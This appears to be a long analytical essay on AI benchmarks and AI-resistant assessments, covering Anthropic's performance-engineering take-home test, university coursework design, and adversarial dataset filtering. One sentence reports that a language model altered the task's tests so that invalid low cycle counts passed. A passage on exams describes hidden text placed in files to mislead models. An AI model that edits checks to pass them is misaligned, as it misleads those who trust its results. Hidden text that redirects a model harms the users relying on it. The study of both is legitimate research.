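The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when their scores are clearly different. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and concluded that hiding the data does not seem to prevent saturation. The most consistent predictors of saturation were the benchmark's age and number of questions.

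This is weak evidence against secrecy, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If hiding the data halved the risk of high saturation, from about 48% to 24%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from about two to one, a difference so small that it could easily be lost in random variation.

The result for the number of questions follows partly from how the index is defined, since a longer test has a smaller statistical error. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, the index is 0.79 (high saturation) on a test of 400 questions and 0.32 (moderate saturation) on a test of 10,000.

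Saturation and leakage are different problems, and secrecy is mainly a defence against leakage. A hidden test will saturate if models really learn to do everything on it, but its scores will still mean what they did before. A public test can show clear gaps between models that come partly from how much of it each has memorised. So even a much larger study of saturation would not show whether secrecy keeps leakage from distorting scores.

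*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, comes closer to answering that question. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, using much the same kind of curve that adaptive tests use, but with models in place of test takers and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

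To look for gaming, they estimated each model's capability twice. One estimate used nine benchmarks on which a major AI developer had publicly reported a score at least once, and the other used ten on which none had. All 19 dated from 2024 or later. If developers were training for the benchmarks they advertise, or reporting only those on which their models did well, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, by an average of only 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. On the benchmark that fixes the scale, that is about 3 percentage points for a model scoring near 50%. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37.

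The check makes a large, general advantage on advertised benchmarks unlikely, at least for the models it covered. It is weaker evidence about leakage, because Ho and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether developers had reported scores, not by whether the questions were public. Their advertised group includes both the private part of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, which is public. If answers from public benchmarks in both groups leaked into training data, the effect would largely cancel out in the comparison.

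A more direct test would compare scores on public and hidden questions from the same benchmark. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes how some evaluators already publish part of their tasks and hold back the rest, so that a better score on the published part can reveal the effect of exposure. The two parts have to be equally hard, which a test maker can arrange by dividing the tasks at random. If evaluators send the hidden tasks through a developer's own service, the comparison also becomes less sensitive with use, because a small gap may then mean that both parts have leaked.

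## Anthropic's hiring test: three versions against successive Claude models

Keeping a take-home hiring test secret does little to stop applicants from using AI, because they can give the questions to a model as soon as they receive them. Anthropic faces this problem with its test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the chips it uses for its Claude models. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026, the test's designer, Tristan Hume, described how he had replaced it twice as new Claude models caught up with the applicants. The first version closely resembled the job, but he deliberately made the third less like it.

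### A task that resembled the job

In late 2023 Anthropic had more promising applicants than its interviewers could handle, so Hume spent two weeks designing a four-hour take-home test. He wanted it to represent the real work, give applicants many chances to show skill, produce a wide spread of scores, and require no specialist knowledge. Anthropic normally asks applicants not to use AI on such tests, but Hume allowed it because engineers use AI at work and he expected a long problem to be hard for AI to finish alone.

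Candidates receive a slow program that runs on a simulator of an imaginary chip. They rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The chip can carry out several instructions in each cycle and apply one instruction to several numbers at once, but the starting program performs one operation at a time. In the version Anthropic later made public, 256 items each move through a branching tree for 16 rounds. In every round, the program looks up a value at each item's position and uses it to calculate which branch the item takes next.

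That makes 4,096 lookups, and the chip can load only two values per cycle, so the program seems to need at least 2,048 cycles. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post by an outside engineer, explains how to avoid this limit. At the top of the tree, all the items need the same value, and one level down there are only two possible values. The program can load these few values once and then choose between them with instructions that don't access memory. This can replace more than half of the lookups, and with other savings the program can finish in under 1,000 cycles.

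The same post calls the task "an OK proxy" for the work of engineers who write compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip. The task leaves out several well-known difficulties of that work, such as the delays that occur when a real chip needs data that is not in its fastest memory.

### How Claude caught up

More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024. Hume estimated that by May 2025, over half of the candidates would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost all candidates wrote in four hours. The test could still identify the very best candidates, but it could no longer rank the rest.

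Hume used Opus 4 to find the point where it began to struggle, and started version 2 there. Candidates now began with code about eight times as fast as the original. He also added new features to the chip and dropped the step of dividing the work between processor cores, which Claude could already do. For reasons unrelated to AI, he cut the time limit from four hours to two. Candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

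This resembles a model filter that uses a single model, except that Hume cut the beginning of one long task instead of dropping separate items. The cut made the test only slightly worse at measuring applicants, because Claude could do that part for anyone. But version 2 also put more weight on clever insights and less on debugging, and Hume says performance engineers still do tough debugging. Luck also matters more in a test that depends on a few insights, which he had originally wanted to avoid.

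Version 1 lasted more than a year and version 2 several months. Hume then watched a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 work on the task in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that memory access made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way to improve further. After two hours it had matched the best result any candidate had achieved in that time, and that candidate had made heavy use of Claude 4.

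The hint makes this comparison imperfect, since knowing that a better solution exists is a good reason to keep looking. Anthropic also ran the model in a more elaborate harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts, where it beat every candidate's two-hour result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that the model had scored higher than any previous human candidate within the time limit. A footnote adds that the score came from a method that ran several attempts in parallel and selected from among them, which no candidate can do in two hours.

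### The options Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce on an unsupervised take-home test. He also thought people who still play a vital role at work should be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they use there. A ban would have let him keep the realistic task but made the test conditions less realistic.

Others suggested keeping the task and passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume objected that Claude works too fast. People typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so a candidate who tried to direct Claude would always be behind it, and the best strategy might be to let it work without intervening.

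That objection is strong for a two-hour test and much weaker for a two-day one, because a good engineer would then have time to understand Claude's program and improve on it. But two days is a lot of unpaid work to ask of an applicant, and Hume did not want to concede that people have an advantage only on tasks longer than a few hours.

### From a realistic problem to puzzles

Hume first tried a harder realistic problem, based on one of the trickiest optimisations he had done at Anthropic. The program had to rearrange a grid of numbers so that rows became columns, on a chip where requests to the same section of memory delay each other. Opus 4.5 reorganised the whole calculation so that the grid did not need rearranging. This would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then failed to find the most efficient solution, but succeeded when Hume repeated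 the test with a setting that allows longer thinking.

If Hume had stopped after Claude's first failure, he would have adopted a test that any candidate could beat by changing one setting. Hume thinks Claude succeeded because engineers on many platforms have struggled with the same problem, which gave it plenty of training data to draw on. That is plausible, although he did not test it.

For version 3, Hume therefore looked for problems that few people had written about. He took the idea from the programming games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players must use very few, oddly restricted instructions. In one of the games, each chip holds only about ten instructions and one or two stored values. Hume wrote a medium-hard puzzle of this kind, in which the aim is to use as few instructions as possible, and Opus 4.5 failed it. He wrote more puzzles, and colleagues less familiar with the problem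 than he was confirmed that people could still outperform Claude.

Version 3 provides no debugging tools. Candidates have to decide whether to print a few intermediate values or have an AI model build a proper debugger, and Hume counts that judgment as part of what the test measures. He also thinks several independent puzzles may make the scores less noisy than one long task.

Hume regrets the loss of realism but writes that it "may be a luxury we no longer have". He defends the puzzles as simulations of novel work. If AI takes over the familiar parts of the job, skill with unfamiliar problems may well matter more. However, the work he says remains for people includes designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying Claude's code, and small self-contained puzzles test little of that. Hume acknowledges that such skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or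 shared background, so version 3 leaves them out partly for practical reasons.

### Cycle counts and time limits

Anthropic released the original task in January 2026 for anyone to try without a time limit. With it came a list of Claude's results, which are for version 2 and its faster starting code:

| Clock cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | many hours in Anthropic's harness |
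| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | casual session in Claude Code |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness |

The best human result in two hours was about 1,790. Anthropic (2026) writes in its notes to the released task that the best human result ever is substantially better than 1,363, but does not disclose the figure.

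A cycle count measures only how fast the finished program runs, so understanding the problem earns no credit. Saving 100 cycles is also much harder near the limit than at the start. Speed-ups can mislead because they depend on the starting code. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's result of 1,363 cycles as a 108-fold speed-up over the released program, which takes 147,734 cycles. But Opus 4.5 started from version 2's code, which takes 18,532 cycles, so its own improvement was about 14-fold.

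Some reported counts are wrong. On the first day after the release, every entry Anthropic received with a reported count below 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier.

Opus 4.5 beat people at two hours but lost to them when they had unlimited time. Claude's count fell by only 6% between 2 and 11.5 hours in the same harness, while the best human count fell by at least 24% between the two-hour test and unlimited time. Different people may have set the two human records, so the drop between them does not show how quickly any one person improves.

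Hume cut the test from four hours to two to make scheduling easier, which also favoured Claude. If people need an hour to understand the problem, the change left them one hour for optimisation instead of three. Anthropic's claim that its model outscored every candidate is correct for the two-hour test, but it would have been harder to make if the test had stayed at four hours.

### Later models on the released task

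Qu and colleagues gave the released task to Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access. The model reached 2,740 cycles in OpenEvolve, an existing search program. In CORAL, their own system, a single agent reached 1,350 cycles, and four agents that shared notes reached 1,103. With the same model, the harness alone changed the result by a factor of about 2.5.

The investment firm Paradigm hosts a public leaderboard for the task. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists 1,378 cycles for Claude Opus 4.8 after three hours and 999 for Claude Fable 5 after four, both in Claude Code. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 reached 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 in 48 hours. These are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce, but the progress is large. Opus 4.5 needed many hours in a special harness to reach about the same result as Opus 4.8 did in three hours with an ordinary tool.

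People outside Anthropic also improved on its published results. One reached 1,218 cycles without a time limit, according to the February 2026 blog post *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*. Around the same time, *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explained how to get below 1,000. Later models may have learned such solutions in training, so Fable 5's result is weaker evidence that it can find the tricks itself. Opus 4.6 is much less likely to have learned them this way, because it came out within weeks of the task. Anthropic has not published the best human result, so it is unclear whether 999 cycles beats it.

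### What the scores say about candidates and about Claude

The best evidence for version 1 is how the people Anthropic hired performed. One early applicant scored far above the rest, and soon after starting work he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's strongest engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and their scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. But Hume doesn't report a correlation between scores and later performance, or how many high scorers disappointed. It's also impossible to know how the rejected candidates would have done.

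Test scores would probably correlate only weakly with job performance among the people hired, even if the test was good, because the people hired all scored highly. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among all applicants and a company hires the top 5% by score. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.21, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 50 people.

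Hume reports only that version 2 served the company well. He writes that version 3 scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far. He gives no coefficient or sample size, and version 3 had been in use for only a couple of months. Past work is also an odd standard for this test, because version 1 was especially valuable for finding good people with little experience, and a comparison with past work cannot show whether version 3 still does that.

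Candidates were allowed to use AI, so all these scores measure a person and a model together. That is reasonable for hiring as long as the person makes a difference. Once Opus 4.5 could pass version 2 alone, a pass no longer showed that the candidate had contributed anything.

Even good evidence about people would not carry over to Claude. A person who optimises code well can probably also debug it and learn a new system, because these skills tend to go together in engineers, but nobody has shown that they do so in the same way in a model. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* also notes that the test does not cover collaboration, communication or instincts that develop over years. Claude's score on version 2 is good evidence that it can optimise a small program quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do a performance engineer's job.

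Anyone who saw only the results of version 3 would instead underestimate Claude, concluding that it was worse than a good applicant at optimising code. Hume chose the type of puzzle in version 3 because Opus 4.5 failed at it. Shortly before, the same model had matched the best candidates on a task much closer to the job.

### Does the third version still hold?

Anthropic does not appear to have published any result for a later model on version 3. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and its successors have done far better on the released task, so it is doubtful that version 3 still defeats the best models. But the released task is a conventional optimisation problem, and progress on it is only indirect evidence about version 3's puzzles, which were designed to be unconventional.

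A hiring test can also stop being useful because the job changes. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Felix Rieseberg (2026) reports that he stopped giving coding interviews to applicants for his own teams at Anthropic in October. He had found them a "weak but useful predictor", but says his most effective engineers now succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. If that applies to performance engineers too, a puzzle that no model can yet solve could still be a poor way to choose them.

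Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, took a different approach. Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a new take-home task that Opus 4.5 solved almost at the first attempt. The company concluded that it would have to rewrite its tasks constantly to keep them just beyond the reach of current models. In its main technical interviews, candidates now use AI and are given more work than they can finish. Interviewers assess what candidates tackle first, how they direct the AI and whether they check its output. One candidate impressed the interviewers without meeting every requirement, partly by noticing a gap in the specification that most others had missed.

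This keeps the test close to the job, and it can remain informative even if a model could do all the coding. But unlike a cycle count, the result depends on an interviewer's judgment. Elicit has not published figures on how well its interviews predict performance either.

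## University coursework designed to resist AI

An employer can let applicants use AI if the job involves working with it. Universities have less freedom, because a degree is supposed to certify what the graduate can do, and they can no longer tell who did the work students complete at home. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 2026 British survey in which 94% of students said they used AI for assessed work.

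Many universities first turned to software meant to detect AI-written text. Ansari cites a test of 14 such detectors in which none reached 80% accuracy. Of the 23 policy documents in Ansari's sample that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them. Many teachers have therefore changed their assignments.

### Five ways to resist AI

Some teachers set tasks that depend on information a model is unlikely to have. An article in Times Higher Education describes a task about keeping beehives at a university, where students know that the hives cannot go on the third floor of the central building and AI supposedly does not. *ACM COMPUTE 2025 Best Practices Track Proceedings* (2025) records similar proposals from computing teachers, such as programs that analyse a student's own recent activities, or tasks that use in-house software. All of these rely on the model lacking information,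 but a student can supply it by typing a sentence about the building or uploading the software's manual. The tasks also test how well students know the place, and may favour those with more experiences to draw on.

Other teachers link problems into a chain, so that each step depends on the one before. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 workshop with about 70 computing teachers. In one participant's course, students spent a semester building a reduced version of a commercial system that had originally taken about a hundred programmers a year. The teacher had noticed that models were bad at handling two linked concerns at once, so students had to break the work into parts before giving it to AI. During the workshop, he realised that he had been teaching them how to break problems down. That skill is useful, but a mark for it is weaker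 evidence that a student can write the code.

A third approach uses images or wording that models tend to handle badly. Two teachers at the workshop now ask for a diagram or video instead of text. These formats also test drawing or presentation skills, and another participant found that students were using AI to write their video scripts. Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *DoPE* that the best models increasingly cope with small changes of wording, such as distracting phrases and typing errors, while changes large enough to mislead them may be obvious to people.

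Shekhar and colleagues instead hide misleading text in exam files. Students see the real question on the page, but a model reading the file finds a different one. In tests on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the most recent from late 2025, this blocked or misled the models in 96.3% of attempts. The method relies on students uploading the whole file and copying the answer without checking it, and gives only partial protection if they copy the visible text. Among students who use AI, it therefore mostly measures how carefully they use it.

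Supervised exams and oral questioning don't depend on any weakness in the models, but they also test memory, speed and nerves. Oral exams also test fluency in speech, and they are better at testing whether students understand a piece of work than whether they could have produced it. Some teachers at the workshop had seen students do well in oral exams by carefully studying AI-written work. Turner (2025), in *How do you design AI-resistant assignments?*, describes a colleague who allows any use of AI on assignments and then questions students about them. Turner thinks a student who can explain everything has achieved the goal. That is right if the goal is to understand the material, but not if it is to write a program unaided.

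### Ding's two propositions

Ding, whose figures on homework and exam marks appeared earlier, also developed a theory of AI-resistant coursework. It has two propositions:

1. A set of linked problems, in which the answer to one is the input to the next, resists AI better than equivalent separate problems.
2. A project with a clear structure and a fixed standard of success measures students more reliably than a fully open-ended one when AI is widely available.

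The argument for the first is that a model has to solve every earlier problem before it can solve a later one. If it gets each stage of a five-stage project right 90% of the time once the earlier stages are right, it will complete all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Ding adds that a long project can exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

The second proposition is about assignments that let students analyse any data they like, where AI can pick a familiar problem with many published solutions. A teacher can prevent this by specifying the data and a target, such as a score of at least 90% on a standard measure of accuracy, measured on data the students haven't seen.

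Ding calls these arguments proofs, but they depend on factual claims about models. Ding says the limits on multi-step reasoning come from the models' architecture and are unlikely to disappear through scaling alone, and expects them to leave a lasting place for human skills.

That no longer looks right for student projects of typical length. Anthropic's take-home test requires many dependent changes to one program, and Claude Fable 5 did far better in four hours than the best human result in two. Modern harnesses also let a model save its work in files and reread only what it needs, so a project need not fit into the context window. In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, Pisan (2026) writes that language models can complete most of the assignments in an introductory AI course. None of this evidence comes from Ding's own projects, but it undermines the reason for expecting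 them to stay hard. Chaining stages together also quickly stops protecting a project as models become more reliable. If the success rate at each stage rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing all five rises from 59% to 95%.

Students can also get around a chain by giving the model one stage at a time and checking each answer. Ding recommends a verifiable checkpoint at every stage in the design procedure, which makes this easier. A fixed standard of success has a similar drawback, since an AI agent can keep trying until it meets the standard.

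### What Ding's data show

Ding compared marks in three courses and allowed AI in everything except the supervised exams. The figures below are average marks out of 100.

| Course | Students | Homework and quizzes | Project or exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Analytics, autumn 2024 | 34 | 93.3 | 91.5 (open-ended project) |
| Python for Data Science and AI, spring 2025 | 41 | 90.6 | 62.8 (supervised exam) |
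| Predictive Analytics, autumn 2025 | 42 | 92.7 | 89.7 or 78.6 (chained project) |

The gap of almost 30 points between homework and exams comes from one course with 41 students. Ding attributes it to AI inflating the homework marks, but some of it may reflect harder exam questions or less learning. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 school students in Turkey. In that trial, unguided access to GPT-4 raised scores in maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by about 17%.

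Ding's paper reports two contradictory averages for the chained project. The text gives 78.6, 13 points below the open-ended project of the year before. The summary table gives 89.7, only 2 points below, a difference that could easily be due to chance in classes of this size.

Marks for the chained project were also more spread out, which Ding takes as a sign that it distinguished better between students. But chaining can spread marks out through luck alone, even if all students are equally able and nobody uses AI. Suppose each student has a 90% chance of solving each of five problems. If the problems are separate, the average mark is 90% and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 13 points. If they are chained and students get no marks after their first mistake, the average falls to 74% and the standard deviation rises to 36 points. Teachers can reduce this effect by giving credit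 for correct work based on an earlier wrong answer.

The best evidence for chained projects comes from the spring 2025 course, which had both projects and exams. Project marks correlated at 0.925 with exam marks, compared with 0.671 for the quizzes. This suggests that the projects ranked students much as a supervised exam did, even though students could use AI on them. Part of the correlation might come from a few students who stopped handing in work, because they would do badly on everything. The paper also reports correlations of 0.954 between projects and the other coursework, and 0.726 between that coursework and exams. If these two figures and the 0.925 describe the same 41 students, they cannot all be correct, because the two would limit the correlation between projects and exams to about 0.90.

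Ding's support for the second proposition is weaker. Most students chose well-known data on inflation in the open-ended project, then used larger datasets and more advanced methods in the more structured version. But the new instructions required a minimum amount of data and particular modelling techniques, which may explain much of the change.

Ding did not run an AI model on any of the assignments, so the study shows how students who could use AI scored but not how well AI would have done alone.

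### Rewriting the questions that AI answers well

Islam and Roelleke (2026), in *Assessment Design in the GenAI Era*, describe a second-year database course they teach to 275 students at a British university. Staff tested draft exam questions on tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek before giving them to students. If a generic prompt produced a nearly complete answer, they rewrote the question and tried again. For example, "List and explain the data warehouse schemas" became "list and classify the main data warehouse schemas".

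This resembles a model filter, except that staff revised questions that a filter would drop. Revision can keep a topic in the exam, which reduces the risk of under-coverage, but it may also add irrelevant difficulty. This is least likely when AI makes mistakes that the course teaches students to avoid. In this course, AI often confused a general description of the data with the design of the tables that store it, and a database student should understand the difference. Staff also added terms specific to the course, so a student who knew databases well but had learned different terms could lose marks.

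The archive contains examples of AI answers from each phase of the work, but no complete record of discarded drafts or of changes to each question, so it can't show what share of questions staff rewrote or how much the rewriting reduced AI's success. The trials also used the kind of prompts that students would probably try first. A teacher at the computing workshop pointed out that students using AI fail some questions only because they can't write the right prompt. AI's failure on a question in these trials is therefore poor evidence of the limits of what a model can do.

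Some questions required students to use AI or a web source. Students pasted in part of the source's answer with a screenshot, wrote their own answer, explained the differences and rated the original. Each step earned up to 3 of 18 points. This makes the use of AI visible, but it also changes what the mark measures, because a third of the points were for quoting and documenting the source and only a sixth were for the student's own answer.

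Average coursework marks were 11.5 out of 18 on questions about the query language SQL and 6.6 on database design. Islam and Roelleke conclude that allowing AI did not give every student top marks. But low marks are weak evidence that the questions resisted AI. On two of the hardest design items, 53% and 70% of students scored zero, and some of them may have left fields empty. In a practice exam, students fully completed only 22 of the 50 responses they started. Twenty of those 22 corrected the AI's answer on a technical point, so the format does seem to reveal some judgment when students finish it.

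### Friction and assurance

Ansari distinguishes between friction, which makes AI's answers worse or harder to obtain, and assurance, which provides evidence of the student's own reasoning. Friction includes asking for local data, very recent material or personal reflection, and becomes less effective as models and tools improve. Assurance comes from in-person supervision or oral questions that students can't predict, so it depends much less on what models can do.

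For example, AI can easily write 500 words on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning. A teacher could instead give students a new case and two studies and ask whether Bandura's theory or a rival explains the case better. The case won't be in the model's training data, but a student can paste it into the prompt, so Ansari counts this as friction. A short oral defence of the essay would provide assurance. Drafts and reflections fall between the two, because students can have AI produce them afterwards.

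Gonsalves argues the opposite in the opinion piece *Contextual assessment design in the age of generative AI* (2025), which recommends tasks set in practical, personal, interdisciplinary and ethical contexts. According to Ansari, Gonsalves expects these tasks to be more resilient because AI struggles with complexity and personal interpretation. A February 2026 article in *Times Higher Education* likewise recommends using local data and lived experience, which it says AI "cannot convincingly fabricate".

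Ansari replies that Gonsalves relies on evidence about models from 2023, and that current tools can complete many contextual tasks. They therefore disagree mainly about how long such tasks will resist AI. Ansari also cites a small experiment at two British universities, in which making tasks more realistic did not help markers recognise work written with AI. Gonsalves acknowledges that the framework has not been empirically validated.

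I find no fault with the reply as far as resistance goes.

A contextual task can still be worth setting once AI can do it. If a business course is meant to teach students to advise real companies, a question about a local company tests more of that ability than an essay on theory. The teacher still needs another way to establish who did the work.

Estimates of how long coursework can resist AI are informal. One of the workshop's organisers thought that programming assignments can be made AI-resistant but remain so for perhaps a semester. Turner, a data science lecturer, wrote in December 2025 that designing them for undergraduates or first-year graduate students "feels impossible". Ansari reviewed 27 sources on assessment design and found only one that set its tasks in an area where AI is weaker.

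Assurance has limits too. In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that students get more illicit help from other people in exams than in assignments. They also knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring, in which software or staff watch students through a webcam, detects cheating effectively. Ansari's framework has not yet been tested in real courses.

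### Why validity matters more than cheating

Dawson and colleagues argue that cheating is a problem mainly because it makes marks a less valid measure of what students can do. An exam that a disabled student can't complete fairly has the same effect, so a measure against cheating can do more harm than good if it excludes capable students.

Dawson and colleagues argue that universities should avoid rules that students will probably break. If a teacher bans AI from a take-home essay but can't enforce the ban, markers will grade the essays on the false assumption that students followed it. Detectors can make this worse by making markers too confident in essays that aren't flagged. They conclude that such assignments are not very useful when much depends on the result.

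Ansari describes a disagreement with the psychologist Guy Curtis, who defends assignments that allow limited use of AI. Curtis would enforce the limits with several imperfect checks, including detectors. These checks could deter some students, but a limit is harder to check than a ban because signs of AI in an essay don't show whether the student used more than the rules allow.

Teachers can also avoid the problem by allowing AI and marking what the student adds. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes this for a course at Rice University. Students work on Bloom filters, which are compact data structures that check whether an item is probably in a set. They earn marks for improving on a stated AI baseline. Anthropic rejected a similar idea for its hiring test because applicants had only two hours. A longer assignment gives students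 more time to improve on the AI's work. But the mark then measures the student's performance with AI, and the teacher has to update the baseline as models improve.

### Effects on students

Researchers could test whether resistant design makes a task unfairly hard by randomly giving students the ordinary or the resistant version in a supervised room without AI. Any difference in marks would then come from the design, but none of these studies ran such an experiment.

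The closest evidence on difficulty comes from a compulsory course, cited by Ansari, that replaced a take-home exam with a supervised one in 2025 but kept the content, marking and examiner the same. Across 1,066 students over five years, the failure rate rose from between 2% and 6% in earlier years to 18% under supervision. The change probably exposed students who had relied on AI, but stress or time pressure may have caused some of the extra failures, and the study cannot separate these effects.

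There is little evidence on reliability, meaning how consistently work is marked. Islam and Roelleke did not measure how well their markers agreed. At the workshop, a teacher of a 700-student programming course described an open-ended project that took a long time to mark. Much of that time was spent coaching assistants to use an unfamiliar marking scheme. She could see at once that much of the code was poor, but doubted that the assistants could do the same without significant training. Oral exams can also be inconsistent unless examiners plan their questions and ask them in the same way each time.

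None of these studies measures how AI-resistant coursework affects disabled students, although there are clear reasons for concern. Twelve graduate students checked whether the exam papers with hidden text looked normal, but a blind student's screen reader usually works from the text in the file and might read the misleading question aloud. A complete ban on AI can also take away assistive tools, and an oral exam may disadvantage a student with a speech impairment. Ansari suggests offering such students another supervised format that tests the same reasoning, such as a written scenario.

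The harm that studies have measured for students writing in a second language comes from AI detectors. In one study that Ansari cites, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, but were almost perfectly accurate on native speakers' essays. Replacing detectors with oral exams removes that harm but may penalise students who speak hesitantly. Islam and Roelleke had many international students but did not compare results by language background, and none of the other studies measures how AI-resistant assignments affect second-language writers.

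## MMLU-Pro, BigCodeBench and earlier sets: when a panel of models picks the questions

Benchmark makers often have thousands of questions, so dropping the ones that models get right is easier than rewriting them. They do this in three main ways. Some use a simple program to find and remove questions whose answers are easy to predict. Others pay people to keep writing questions until a particular model gets one wrong. The third way, now common, is to run a panel of models on a pool of questions and drop those that enough of the models solve.

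### What chance does to a filtered score

A model that solves each of 1,000 items half the time will fail about 500 of them in the filtering run. If the test maker keeps only those, the model's score on them from that run is zero, but it will score about 50% when it tries again, because they are no harder than the rest.

In a real pool, some items are hard. If the model always solves 400 items, never solves another 400 and solves the last 200 half the time, the filter keeps about 500, and the model scores about 10% on its second try. The rise from zero to 10% is due to luck, and the remaining failures are real.

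A panel reduces the effect but does not remove it. Suppose eight models each have a 50% chance of solving each item, and the test maker drops the items that more than four of them solve. In the filtering run, the eight average 39% on the kept items. An equally good ninth model that did not take part would score 50%.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite effect on leaderboards, where the top model has usually benefited from luck as well as ability. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the 79.2% scored by the two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified. To check their method, they ranked the models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. A filter can be checked in a similar way by collecting new answers to the same tasks.

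Even that does not help if a model gives the same answer every time, because it will fail the same items again, including any that are not difficult for any other model.

### AFLite: removing what is easy to predict

*WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems, introduced AFLite, a filtering algorithm meant to remove accidental clues rather than to make tests hard. Such clues are common in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the examples had habits that reveal it.

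Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the algorithm in detail:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to convert every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a very simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
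3. For each example, calculate the share of predictions that were correct.
4. Remove a batch of the most predictable examples and start again from step 2. Stop when too few examples exceed a set level of predictability, or when the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

On SNLI, a large inference dataset, this left 182,000 of 550,000 training examples. A strong model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

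There is good evidence that the algorithm removed misleading clues. Le Bras and colleagues tested models on sentence pairs in which the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first but does not follow from it. A model trained on all of SNLI got 28% of these right, one trained on the third that the algorithm kept got 46%, and one trained on a random third got 20%. But this does not make 62% a better estimate of ability than 92%. An example can be predictable because it contains a clue or because it is easy, and AFLite removes it in either case. When they applied AFLite to photographs, the monarch butterfly pictures it kept included a cocoon, while the ones it removed looked much more alike. A test made from the kept pictures therefore requires more than recognising an ordinary butterfly.

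### Adversarial NLI: writing items that fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people try to fool the model directly. A crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, and wrote a sentence that fitted the label. If the model labelled the sentence correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the sentences that had fooled the model. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered that it neither followed from the passage nor contradicted it.

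The test set contains only confirmed mistakes, so the first-round model, a version of Google's BERT, scored 0% on that round's test. Yet in the same round, it had given the intended label in about 70% of the workers' attempts to trick it, and checkers confirmed real mistakes in only 18% of all attempts.

Luck explains little of this. In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues used several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, each trained from a different random starting point, and gave workers a randomly chosen copy at each turn. If the workers had mostly found quirks of individual copies, the other copies would have done well on the resulting items. But the models scored 19% and 20%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the weaknesses were common to this type of model.

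They were also fairly easy to reduce. BERT's score on the first round's test rose from 0% to 44% when its training data included examples from that round, and to 57% when it also included examples from the second round.

### MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard: letting a panel vote

MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, stopped separating the best models in 2024, when most of them scored 86–87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small open models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. Four of the eight were versions of Meta's Llama 2. Wang and colleagues then added questions from other sources, increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the result.

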